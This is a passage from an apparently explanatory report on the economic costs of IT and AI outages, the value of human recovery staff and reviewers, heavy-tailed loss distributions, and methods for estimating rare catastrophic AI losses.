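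Insured losses are a poor measure of economic losses, partly because they depend heavily on the speed of recovery. Policies usually exclude the first four to twelve hours of an outage, according to Cappelletti. With an eight-hour waiting period, the firm in the example could claim $4 million of the $12 million it lost. If its staff restored service after eight hours, it would still lose $8 million but could claim nothing. Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025) reports that the worst phase of the AWS outage lasted 2 hours and 36 minutes, which is shorter than any of these waiting periods. That helps explain why Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025) puts the likely insured loss at only about $40 million, near the bottom of the range.

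The economic figures are also incomplete. The $5.4 billion figure for the CrowdStrike outage leaves out smaller companies, most of the world outside the United States, and knock-on losses at businesses that depended on the ones directly hit. It also omits losses to patients and passengers, who bear the external cost when a hospital or an airline has too few staff to cope without its computers.

Some early guesses are too high. CU Boulder (2025) mentions experts who put the economic impact of the AWS outage at hundreds of billions of dollars. The US economy produces roughly $85 billion a day, so even $200 billion would be more than two days of national output. The outage lasted less than a day and left most businesses open. The $5–15 billion estimate for November 2025 appears, from its date, to refer to Cloudflare, a company that routes web traffic, whose network failed for several hours on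 18 November. This estimate also deserves little weight, because it has no method and no stated kind of loss, so it can't be compared with the others.

### What the outages show about recovery

CrowdStrike's faulty update cost some industries far more than others. Parametrix estimated that it cost six large airlines about $860 million in total and the 130 manufacturers in the Fortune 500 only $36 million, although the manufacturers had about 18 times the revenue. Estimating hourly losses from revenue would therefore give badly wrong figures for both groups.

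Recovery also varied within an industry. Delta was still cancelling flights five days after the update, when other airlines had largely recovered. It claimed to have lost $500 million, while Parametrix's average for the six airlines was $143 million. Some of the gap may be due to Delta's slower recovery, though Delta gave its figure while preparing to sue and may have depended more on the affected computers. The update kept computers from starting, so technicians often had to go to each one and delete the faulty file by hand. Parametrix found that industries using physical computers took longer to recover than those running in the cloud.

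CrowdStrike offered customers about $60 million in credits, around 1% of the estimated loss to the Fortune 500 alone. It also argued that its contract capped its liability to Delta at less than $10 million. Its shareholders lost money when the share price fell, but its customers bore most of the direct cost of the outage.

The November 2026 grounding shows how long losses can continue after a system is back. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures for 4 hours and 21 minutes on a Friday afternoon. This left aircraft and crews in the wrong places, and by Monday morning airlines had cancelled more than 18,500 flights. On Sunday, American cancelled 22% of its schedule and United 3%. The stop may have hit American's airports at a worse time of day, so the difference is not clear evidence that United planned better.

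Bernstein's central estimate of the cost to the four largest airlines was $345 million. Other carriers could take the total above half a billion, according to *Ground Stop Could Cost U.S. Airlines Hundreds of Millions of Dollars* (Vasile, 2026). Neither figure includes passengers' time. Assuming each cancelled flight had 100 passengers who each lost ten hours, and valuing their time at $50 an hour, passengers lost about $925 million. On these assumptions, the transportation secretary's figure of "billions" is not far-fetched, and the airlines' accounts leave out most of the cost.

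### When AI services go down

An outage of an AI service is a natural experiment, because users lose the tool at a time they did not choose. Researchers could estimate how much work continues without the tool by comparing these users' output with that of similar people who still had it.

Few researchers have estimated what the ability to recover is worth during an outage. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that share trading fell while ChatGPT was down, especially in companies with recent news. Some investors had evidently come to rely on it. The fall in trading doesn't measure lost output, however, and an investor who trades an hour late may lose nothing.

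Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 resembled a long outage. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, as people found ways around the ban. In a later study of more than 36,000 users, they found that less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones did less on routine tasks.

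The share of work kept going, as used in the outage formula, was about 50% in the first study and above 100% for some people in the second. These results vary too much to support a forecast. They also come from a time when AI did far less of the work, so an outage now would presumably do more harm. Neither study estimates the monetary value of the lost output.

A more useful study would compare firms that had kept people who could do the work without AI with firms that had not, during the same AI outage. The difference in lost output, including losses to customers, would be a direct estimate of what those people were worth during the outage. Nobody seems to have published such a study, although AI providers record outages to the minute and firms know whom they employ.

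### Skills that fade

People lose their capacity to do the work if they don't practise, unlike a backup generator, which keeps its capacity if somebody services it. The 40% in the example may therefore be accurate only on the day the firm hands the work to AI.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. They compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All the doctors were experienced, and the later examinations measure how people used to AI perform without it, which is what matters in an outage.

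The study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so other changes, such as the centres being busier in the second period, could explain part of the fall. Lack of practice also seems unlikely to explain all of it. The doctors still did 648 examinations without AI in the second period, against 795 in the first. It would be surprising if 18% less practice made them 21% worse within three months. They may have got used to waiting for the tool to point something out. That would be easier to reverse than a lost skill, though perhaps not within the first hours of an outage.

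In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed 42 staff in cancer radiotherapy through their first year with an AI planning system. Planning became 15% faster and confidence rose, but after a few months one specialist said, "My intuition is rusting," and others described approving plans they could not explain. The evidence is mostly interviews and observation, and the researchers did not test how well the staff planned without the system. Still, it suggests that a hospital could lose its ability to recover during an outage while all its usual measures of performance improve.

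Skills fade at different rates. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014 and found that their instrument scanning and manual control had held up fairly well. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and working out what had failed. By analogy, office staff could still type in a payment but might not notice that it was the wrong one.

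Catalini and colleagues treat expertise as a stock that people build up through routine work. The simplest equation for a stock of this kind is

yearly change in skill = skill gained from practice − decay rate × current skill

As with the shared stock of knowledge in Kallel and El Louadi's model, a lasting fall in practice eventually shrinks skill by the same proportion, but it takes years. Suppose that practice falls to a quarter, that the decay rate is 0.3 a year, and that the share of work the staff can keep going is proportional to their skill. After t years, that share is

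10% + 30% × e^(−0.3t)

| Years after practice falls | Share of work kept going | Yearly value before staff costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | $2.4 million |
| 1 | 32% | $1.9 million |
| 2 | 26% | $1.6 million |
| 5 | 17% | $1.0 million |
| Long run | 10% | $0.6 million |

A firm that tested its staff soon after the change would find almost nothing wrong. After two years the staff would be worth little more than the $1.5 million they cost, and after five years much less. A manager who then dismissed them would be right about their present value, but that value would have fallen because of the earlier decision to stop their practice. Drills that kept skill at its original level would be worth up to $1.8 million a year in the long run. The rate of skill decay used here is invented, and nobody has measured the real rate for most office work.

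A whole profession can also lose skill when firms cut entry-level jobs and, as Catalini and colleagues point out, when experts record what they know and so help train the systems that replace them. But they expect AI to make practice cheaper, through simulations that let people learn faster than they would on the job. A payroll clerk, for example, could rehearse ten outages in an afternoon. If simulated practice works as well as the real thing, a firm could keep much of its recovery capacity without giving up much automation.

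### If AI does the repairs

AI may soon restore service faster than people can, if it doesn't already. An agent can read millions of log entries in minutes and try repairs on a copy of the system at any hour. If it cut the firm's outages from 12 hours to 3, the value of the staff who keep 40% of the work going would fall from $2.4 million a year to $0.6 million. The firm should probably not keep them, because they cost $1.5 million.

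This is a good argument for most outages, but it assumes that the repairing AI works when other systems are down. The Cloudflare failure of November 2025 also made ChatGPT unreachable for many users. Computers that could not start after CrowdStrike's update could not run a repair agent. Suppose that in nine outages out of ten, AI restores service in 3 hours, but in the tenth it is down too and people take the full 12 hours to restore service. The average outage then lasts 3.9 hours, and the staff are worth $0.78 million a year.

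A reliable repair AI can justify a smaller staff, but the firm should choose the remaining people for their ability to work without any of the systems that might fail together. They will have fewer real outages to learn from, because the AI will handle all but the hardest.

### Work that people can no longer do by hand

Some systems do more work than any affordable number of people could. When AI handles a million customer requests a day, keeping enough clerks on staff to cover 40% of them would cost more than most outages. People could then keep almost none of the work going by hand, so recovery staff might seem to be worth close to nothing.

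Staff who can handle only a few cases by hand can still prevent much of the loss if some cases matter more than others. Suppose they can handle only 2% of the firm's cases during an outage, but the most important 2% account for 30% of the loss. If staff can identify those cases and handle them first, they save $3.6 million per outage, or $1.8 million a year. Similarly, a hospital that can't process all its admissions by hand can still admit emergencies if someone can identify them without the computer. The FAA made this kind of choice when it grounded flights. It stopped new departures, and every aircraft already in the air landed safely.

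Some work, such as balancing the supply on a power grid second by second, is too fast for people to do even the most valuable 2% of it. The ability to recover then consists of a safe way to stop and a second system that does not depend on the first. The same formula gives its value, with the cost of the spare system replacing salaries. People would still have to know when to switch to the spare system, a skill that also fades without practice.

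## Why rare, very large losses dominate the estimate

The estimates so far multiply how often something goes wrong by the average loss. As in the payroll example, that average can depend mostly on events that don't happen in a typical year. Losses have a heavy tail when very large ones are rare but still frequent enough to account for much of the average.

### The Pareto distribution

The usual model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, which the economist Vilfredo Pareto used in the 1890s to describe incomes. It has a minimum loss and a tail index, written α:

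chance that a loss exceeds x = (minimum loss ÷ x)^α

A lower tail index means a heavier tail, so very large losses are more common. Suppose each AI failure costs at least $10,000. With a tail index of 1, one failure in 10 costs more than $100,000 and one in 100 costs more than $1 million. With a tail index of 2, these chances fall to one in 100 and one in 10,000.

If the index is above 1, two more formulas follow:

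average loss = minimum loss × α ÷ (α − 1)

share of expected loss from losses over k times the minimum = k^(1 − α)

For losses over 1,000 times the minimum, here $10 million, they give:

| Tail index | Average loss | Chance that a failure costs over $10 million | Share of expected loss from such failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $110,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| 1.5 | $30,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 3% |
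| 2 | $20,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% |

Rare events dominate a heavy-tailed estimate only if the tail index is low enough. At an index of 1.1, one failure in 2,000 does as much damage as the other 1,999 together. At 1.5, an analyst who ignored every loss above $10 million would produce an estimate only 3% too low.

### Why a short record usually looks too good

In the example with an index of 1.1, the true average loss is $110,000. In a record of 100 failures, the largest loss has an even chance of being below about $920,000. If it is $920,000, the record's average will be around $49,000, less than half the true figure. Raising that average to $110,000 usually takes a single loss of about $6 million, and only about one record in twelve contains a loss that large.

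A few records contain a much larger loss and produce estimates that are far too high. One loss of $100 million adds $1 million to the average loss across 100 failures. These overestimates offset the underestimates from the other records, so the method is right on average over all the records that might have occurred. But the analyst has only one record, and the estimate from it is probably too low.

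More data helps slowly. With 10,000 failures, the typical record still averages only about $70,000.

### When the average is infinite

At an index of exactly 1, losses ten times as large are ten times as rare, so each tenfold range of sizes adds the same amount to the average. These ranges continue without end, so the average is infinite. Below 1, each range adds more than the one before. The average of any real record of losses is still finite, but it tends to keep rising as the record gets longer.

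An obvious objection is that nobody can lose more than everything. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, accept that the amount of money in the world is finite. They answer that infinite-mean models often fit the observed losses better, and that putting a cap on losses can give varying or even misleading results. If losses above the cap count as equal to it, and C is the cap divided by the minimum loss, then

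average loss with a cap = minimum loss × [1 + (C^(1 − α) − 1) ÷ (1 − α)]

In the example, where the minimum loss is $10,000 and the index is 0.8, raising the cap from $100 million to $1 trillion raises the average loss about sevenfold, from $275,000 to $1.95 million. An analyst can't tell from records of ordinary failures which cap is right. The cap matters much less at an index of 1.1, where the same change raises the average from $70,000 to $94,000, and it hardly matters at 1.5.

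The system itself enforces some caps on losses. If a bank blocks an agent's payments beyond $5,000 a day, the agent cannot pay out more than that, whatever goes wrong. It may still cause harm that the payment limit does not prevent, such as leaking customers' records.

### From heavy tails to external costs

The case for rare events dominating the external cost of weaker oversight has four steps:

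1. Losses from AI failures have a heavy tail with a low index.
2. Weaker oversight makes the largest losses more likely.
3. Rare events therefore dominate the external cost of weaker oversight.
4. Estimates based on ordinary incidents are therefore too low.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt makes a related argument that cost-benefit analysis of AI rules should give more weight to the worst outcomes.

Rare, very large losses dominate the external cost even more when a firm's assets are limited. Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets compensates its victims in full until the money runs out. At an index of 1.1, the average failure costs $110,000, of which the firm pays about $60,000. The other $50,000 is external, and all of it comes from the one failure in 2,000 that costs more than $10 million. Those failures cause only about half of the total loss.

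### Tail indices in other fields

Too few AI failures have cost estimates to calculate a tail index, so the evidence comes from losses that seem comparable. A common method is the Hill estimator, which uses only the largest losses in a record. The analyst divides each of these losses by the smallest among them and averages the natural logarithms of the ratios. The reciprocal of that average is the estimated tail index.

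The estimate of the tail index is imprecise in small samples. Its standard error is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of losses used. With fifty large losses and an estimate of 1.0, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.72 to 1.28. The average loss is 4.6 times the minimum if the index is 1.28, and infinite if the index is 1 or less. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) notes in a footnote that nobody can say for sure that a real dataset comes from an infinite-mean model.

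Two studies cited by Chen and Wang put the tail index for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found values below 1 for losses from 2008 to 2020, largely regardless of business sector. It concluded that a tail this heavy could make cyber risk uninsurable.

Other figures suggest that the tail gets thinner as losses grow. In the data behind *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), 5% of losses exceed $10 million, 1.4% exceed $100 million and 0.17% exceed $1 billion. The share falls by a factor of 3.6 between the first two thresholds, which implies a tail index of 0.55, and by a factor of 8.2 between the last two, which implies 0.92. In a Pareto tail, the two indices would be equal. A rising index is typical of a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve and the average loss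 is always finite. The study fits a lognormal distribution to the same data.

The choice between the two models affects whether the largest losses dominate the estimate less than it seems. The average loss in that study is about 160 times the median. In a lognormal distribution with that ratio, the largest 1% of losses would still account for about 80% of the expected loss. Losses from data breaches alone are less skewed, but in *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) the average loss across 1,877 breaches is still 60 times the median.

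The most recent estimate concerns events that hit several organisations at once. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, had a language model sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 into isolated losses and losses with a shared cause. This produced more than 150 shared events, whose sizes they measured by the number of victims. The tail index was 0.74, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. They then valued the largest event, a 2023 attack through the file-transfer program MOVEit, at $2 billion and extrapolated:

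| Size of event | Average years between events | Size ÷ years |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 4.2 | $0.5 billion a year |
| $20 billion | 28 | $0.7 billion a year |
| $200 billion | 206 | $1.0 billion a year |
| $2 trillion | 906 | $2.2 billion a year |

The last column, which is not in their paper, shows what an infinite average means in practice. The rarer and larger the event, the more it adds to the yearly expected loss. All of this is very uncertain. The 206 years is an average over 10,000 refits of the model, with a standard deviation of 621 years. The number of victims is an imperfect measure of dollar losses. A lognormal curve or a Pareto curve with a cut-off also fitted the data slightly better, though not significantly. Henderson and colleagues find the result reassuring because insurers survived two natural disasters in the past 20 years that each cost more than $200 billion.

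Bank operational losses come from errors, fraud and failed systems, so they are probably the closest match to AI failures inside firms. Chen and Wang report that a 2004 study by Marco Moscadelli found indices between 0.7 and 1.2 in eight lines of business. Six of the eight were below 1, but only two significantly so.

In *A multivariate piecing-together approach with an application to operational loss data* (2012), two business lines had indices of about 1.22 and 0.98. The difference is small, but analysts can calculate the average of the worst losses only for the first line, because that average does not exist for the second. Moscadelli instead uses the median of the worst losses, which always exists. At an index of 0.8, for example, the median loss among those above $10 million is $24 million. The median is stable, but it can't replace the average in an estimate of external cost, because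 multiplying it by the number of failures does not give the total loss.

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) estimated a tail index of 0.7, give or take 0.1, for the costs of nuclear accidents, with no sign of a cut-off. Engineers' safety analyses had implied that accidents costing much more than $1 billion would practically never happen, but the 2011 Fukushima disaster alone may cost $170 billion.

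*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) questions whether one distribution can describe all the accidents. Including Fukushima in the same Pareto distribution would require an index of about 0.4. The study's tests instead suggest that the largest accidents are "dragon kings", events too large to belong to the distribution that the others follow. If so, even a perfect fit to the smaller accidents would underestimate the largest. The same could be true of AI, where a disaster might have little in common with the invented citations and wrong refunds that are usually recorded.

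### Do AI losses have heavy tails?

The evidence from AI itself is limited. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, but they believe the worst incidents are becoming more costly. Their first example is an error by Air Canada's chatbot that cost the airline a few hundred dollars. In 2025, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google over false statements in AI search results, which it says cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues expect that some wrongful death lawsuits could settle for similar amounts. They also cite experiments in which AI systems' capabilities improved faster than their reliability.

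These cases do not show that the tail index has fallen, because the largest loss usually grows with the number of incidents even when the distribution of losses stays the same. With 3.8 times as many incidents, the growth that Trout and colleagues measured, the largest loss would typically be 3.4 times as big at an index of 1.1 and 5.3 times as big at 0.8. The lawsuits are also examples chosen to illustrate a trend, and courts have yet to decide many of them. Trout and colleagues say only that the distribution "could become heavy-tailed" if nobody controls the worst risks.

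The expected loss falls as incidents become less frequent and rises as they become more severe. If incidents per unit of use fell by 80%, the average incident would have to become five times as costly to cancel the gain. A fall in the index from 1.5 to 1.1 would multiply the average loss by 3.7, so with 80% fewer incidents, each use of AI would still be about a quarter less costly to society. A fall to 1.05 would multiply the average loss by seven and make each use 40% more costly. Telling 1.1 from 1.05 would take almost 2,000 incidents with known losses, and no public list has close to that many.

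*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) gives a theoretical argument for heavy tails. In its model, some property of an AI system, such as its computing power or the strength of attacks on it, varies at random. Nothing goes wrong until that property crosses a threshold, when the system jumps to a harmful state. Suppose the loss equals $1 million divided by the distance past the threshold. If all small distances are equally likely, the chance of exceeding a large loss falls tenfold when the loss is ten times larger, which is a Pareto tail with an index of 1.

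This result depends on losses growing without limit close to the threshold, which they don't do in Perrier's main example. In that example, the jump grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold, so the loss is smallest just beyond it. A very large loss then requires the property to go far past the threshold, and the tail is heavy only if that happens often. Perrier describes how AI losses could come to have a heavy tail but has no data to show that they do.

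Losses from AI systems taken together seem likely to have a heavy tail. Comparable losses do, and many firms depend on the same few models, so one flaw can cause many losses at once. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) adds that replacing people with AI can lower the average error while creating a small chance of extreme failure. But a tool that drafts replies to hotel guests has little chance of causing a $10 million loss, so there is no reason to give it the same tail as an agent that can change a bank's software.

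### Would the missing check have stopped the disaster?

The value of a check is the loss it prevents. If a reviewer catches 80% of errors of every size, then at an index of 1.1 the review saves an average of $88,000 per error, half of it from errors that would have cost more than $10 million. If the reviewer catches 80% of the smaller errors but none of those above $10 million, the saving falls to $44,000 per error. The large errors cause half of the expected loss without this reviewer and more than 80% of what remains with one, but dismissing the reviewer would add only the cost of the smaller errors that the reviewer would have caught.

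Reviewers may well miss the largest errors, because these are rare and people are bad at spotting what they seldom see. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did.

Costly errors can also look ordinary. Each false shortfall that Horizon reported looked like any other gap in a till, and the scandal grew large because there were so many. A reviewer who approves a software change with a hidden security flaw sees the same few lines of code whether the flaw will cost nothing or $1 billion.

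Other large errors are easy to spot. A clerk who might overlook a payment of $1,100 instead of $1,000 will probably query one of $1 million, and many firms require a second signature above a certain amount. Whether larger errors are easier or harder to catch probably varies by task. A test with planted errors of different severity would settle this, but nobody seems to have published one.

The case is stronger for people's ability to stop a system. In 2002, William Reed and Barry Hughes showed that something which grows exponentially until a random moment ends up with a Pareto distribution. Applied to a spreading failure that staff are equally likely to stop in any given minute, their result gives

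tail index = time for the damage to double ÷ (0.69 × average time to stop it)

Suppose the damage starts at $10,000 and doubles every hour. If staff take 58 minutes on average to stop it, the index is 1.5 and the average loss is about $30,000. If the firm cuts its night shift and the average time rises to 79 minutes, the index falls to 1.1 and the average loss rises to about $110,000. Beyond 87 minutes, the average loss is infinite in theory, and in practice it depends on how much there is to damage. A slightly slower response therefore makes the largest losses much more likely.

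This applies only to damage that causes further damage, such as a bad instruction that one agent passes to several others. Knight Capital's losses grew by a roughly steady $10 million a minute, so taking twice as long to stop the system would only have doubled them. The NotPetya attack of 2017 did spread from computer to computer, but companies that had not yet been hit switched off their machines when they heard about it. This worked because there were people who could shut the machines down. Henderson and colleagues give these shutdowns as a reason why real losses may be smaller than a Pareto curve predicts.

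Some historical evidence suggests that oversight can reduce the worst outcomes in particular. After premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and anaesthetists in the United States began pooling malpractice claims to learn from them. According to Trout and colleagues, deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up peer inspections and shared its incident data, and partial core melts and other serious incidents became much rarer. Equipment also improved in those years, so these gains can't all be credited to oversight. The programmes also worked mainly by changing how people ran the systems, which differs from approving outputs one at a time.

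Weaker oversight probably makes the largest losses more likely when it delays stopping an AI system or ends the study of near misses. Weakening a reviewer's checks on individual outputs may or may not have the same effect, so the analyst needs evidence about that reviewer.

Even where rare, very large losses dominate the total, an estimate from ordinary incidents can still be too high. A short record tends to understate the average loss, but newspapers and courts mostly record failures large enough to attract attention. If nine in ten small losses go unreported, the average of the reported losses will be too high. An analyst who multiplies that average by a count of all failures could easily overestimate the total.

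### The dismal theorem

Economists have debated a similar question about climate change. In standard models, an extra dollar is worth more to poorer people. Under a common assumption about how much more, a dollar is worth 10,000 times as much when someone's consumption falls to 1% of today's level. A possible collapse in consumption can therefore weigh heavily in the estimate even if it is very unlikely.

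In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) considers people who must estimate from limited data how widely outcomes can vary. If they knew the spread of a bell curve exactly, they could ignore extreme outcomes as too improbable. Because they have to estimate the spread, they must allow for the chance that it is much larger than it looks, which gives their forecast a heavy tail. As outcomes get worse, the value of an extra dollar then rises faster than the probability of those outcomes falls. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is that, for any finite amount of data, the expected value of an extra dollar in the future grows without limit as the worst possible outcome approaches zero consumption.

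Weitzman gets a finite answer by setting a floor under consumption, based on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If he values civilisation, per person, at 100 times a year's consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's level. If he values it at 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%, where a dollar is worth a million times as much as today. As with the cap on Pareto losses, some limit must exist, but nobody knows where it is, and the answer depends on it.

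William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only if the tail is very heavy and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He developed the reply in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). The second condition has absurd consequences, since a society that accepted it would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision. Nordhaus also looked at past collapses in consumption and found that their tail did not seem heavy enough for the theorem to apply.

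Robert Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), agreed that the value of an extra dollar must have an upper limit. This limit keeps the expected value finite even if the tail is heavy. Depending on the limit and on how risk-averse people are, a thin-tailed distribution can justify spending more on prevention than a heavy-tailed one, because it may put more probability on outcomes that are bad but not extreme.

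These replies remove the infinity, but Weitzman's practical point still holds that an estimate can depend heavily on a limit nobody has measured, as it did above with the cap of $100 million or $1 trillion. The theorem matters little for a single firm's choice to drop a reviewer. Weitzman says that heavy tails are a much smaller concern when a risk touches only a small part of society's wealth, because that limits the exposure. But he lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen catastrophes that might compare with climate change at their worst, so the theorem is more relevant to the few AI systems that could do damage on that scale.

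Nordhaus's most useful objection here is that the theorem leaves out policy. He points out that if no policy could stop the worst asteroids, their cost would be irrelevant to any decision, however large it was. He suggests a practical test, using the example of how close to a fault line people may build. Planners calculate the best distance ignoring earthquakes rarer than once in 100 years, then repeat the calculation with a limit of 1,000 years, 10,000 years and so on. If the recommended distance stops changing much, the extreme tail does not determine the policy.

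The same test works for a reviewer. Suppose review costs $100 per case and the AI makes one harmful error in 1,000 cases, so that review costs $100,000 per error. The reviewer catches 80% of errors of every size, and the minimum loss is again $10,000. The expected saving per error is then:

| Tail index | Losses capped at $100 million | Losses capped at $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $220,000 | $1.56 million |
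| 1.0 | $82,000 | $155,000 |
| 1.1 | $56,000 | $75,000 |
| 1.5 | $24,000 | $24,000 |

At an index of 0.8, review is worth its cost under either cap, even though the two savings differ by a factor of seven. At 1.1 or above, it isn't worth its cost under either. The choice of cap changes the conclusion only when the index is close to 1, so an analyst can sometimes give firm advice even when the estimate is uncertain.

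The catch rate for large errors can matter more than the cap. If the reviewer misses every error that would cost more than $10 million, the saving at an index of 0.8 is $95,000 under both caps, so review is no longer worth $100,000. Measuring that catch rate with planted errors is far easier than finding out the largest loss an AI failure could cause.

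## Putting numbers on losses that have never happened

No recorded AI failure has cost anything close to $100 billion, so nobody can calculate from past cases how often such a loss will happen. Analysts who need a figure can write scenarios and have experts estimate their cost, use the loss pattern of a similar risk, multiply the chance of a crisis by its cost, or ask forecasters. Each method relies on somebody's judgement, which limits how reliable the estimate can be.

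### Asking underwriters to price a story

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. An analyst who relies on records counts only the observed events, and so tends to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst loss so far. "Dark speculation" is their procedure for imagining more events and pricing them:

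1. An agency writes a detailed story of one AI catastrophe, including who does what and in which order.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price insurance, estimates how often the story would come true and what it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates and publishes them with the story.
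5. The agency starts on a new story, and stops when another round would cost more than it is worth.

The combined estimate is the sum of frequency × average loss over all observed and imagined events. Suppose the underwriters expect AI agents to corrupt a national payments system once in 200 years, at a cost of $40 billion. That scenario adds $200 million a year to the expected loss. If an analyst who never writes scenarios has a 25% chance of thinking of it anyway, the analyst's estimate is $150 million a year too low on average.

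Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently, because someone who has spent weeks describing a catastrophe vividly may come to think it likely. An underwriter can find the same story frightening and still put its frequency near zero. The procedure works only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. Underwriters who are just as anxious raise false alarms that an analyst who had never heard the story would avoid.

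The procedure copies an exercise the US Treasury runs for terrorism insurance. In its 2024 request for data, the Treasury described a car bomb in central Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, on a day with a light south-westerly wind. It asked insurers how much they would lose on damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. Insurers can answer this fairly well because they know which buildings and employers they cover in Atlanta.

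But the Treasury asked mainly for losses, not probabilities. The exercise is therefore decent evidence that experts can put a cost on a detailed catastrophe, but no evidence that they can estimate how often it will happen, which dark speculation also requires. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the cost estimates but assume that the errors average out to zero, which nobody can check before a catastrophe. The sum also counts some losses twice if stories overlap, for example by starting with the same faulty update. Publishing the stories could also give attackers ideas.

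The stories are most useful for valuing oversight when they include a point where somebody could have prevented the loss. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. If a monitoring system had flagged the request to the AI, security agencies could have searched the laboratories that held the ingredients. Underwriters could price such a story with and without the check. The difference, minus the part the responsible organisation would bear itself, is the external cost of removing the check.

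### Borrowing another technology's losses

Perrier's "lookalike" method starts from a process that has a record. The analyst splits the work into stages, such as forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them, and finds a loss distribution for each stage. Where AI takes over a stage, the analyst borrows the distribution of a similar technology, such as older warehouse robots, and adds a small chance of something much worse:

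chance that a loss exceeds x = (1 − ε) × chance in the borrowed data + ε × chance among extreme failures

Here ε is the share of failures that are extreme. The analyst then simulates the whole process many times, with and without AI, letting failures at one stage cause failures at the next.

Suppose the payroll company borrows an average of $3,000 per bad run from older software, and guesses that an extreme failure would cost $5 million on average:

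| Share of failures that are extreme | Average loss per failure |
|---|---|
| None | $3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $3,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $8,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $53,000 |

The $3,000 comes from the borrowed data, and the rest comes from numbers that experts choose. Relying on those numbers is the method's main weakness, because the extreme failures are what the analyst doesn't know about.

Perrier also describes a version that starts with the old distribution unchanged, refits it as the AI's record grows, and tests whether its shape still fits. This method corrects the estimate for ordinary losses fairly quickly. But if one failure in 1,000 is extreme, the company would need about 700 failures to have an even chance of seeing an extreme one.

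Perrier demonstrates the method on a simulated supply chain, but banks have used the same idea in practice. Under the Basel II rules of 2004, a bank that modelled its own losses from errors and fraud had to supplement its records with data on losses elsewhere in the industry. Regulators later scrapped these models, partly because banks' methods differed so much that nobody could compare the results. Analysts who borrow distributions for AI will have even more choices to make, since they must also decide what AI resembles.

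### Crisis accounting

Bank regulators have a simpler way to value protection against rare disasters:

yearly benefit = fall in the yearly chance of a crisis × cost of a crisis

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, used it in 2010 to assess stricter capital requirements. It found that a typical country had a banking crisis every 20 to 25 years. The median estimate of the cost was 63% of one year's output, spread over many years. By its models, raising banks' capital from 7% to 8% of their risk-weighted assets would cut the yearly chance of a crisis from about 4.6% to 3.0%:

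(4.6% − 3.0%) × 63% = 1.0% of output a year

The extra capital would make loans more expensive and lower output by about 0.09%. The cost of a crisis was very uncertain, ranging from 19% of a year's output if the economy fully recovered to 158% if much of the damage was permanent. But even at 19%, the benefit of the extra capital was 0.3% of output, more than three times the output lost through more expensive loans, so the recommendation didn't depend on which figure was right.

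Eric Posner and Glen Weyl proposed in 2013 that financial regulators adopt a standard "cost of a statistical crisis", much as safety regulators use a standard value for preventing a death. Each agency would then only need to estimate how much a rule changes the chance of a crisis. After working through six financial rules, including the Basel standards, the legal scholar John Coates replied in 2015 that such calculations amount to guesswork. He argued that small changes in debatable assumptions reverse the answer, and that the precise-looking result can disguise a policy choice. Posner and Weyl answered that regulators who refuse to calculate still guess, but do so less openly.

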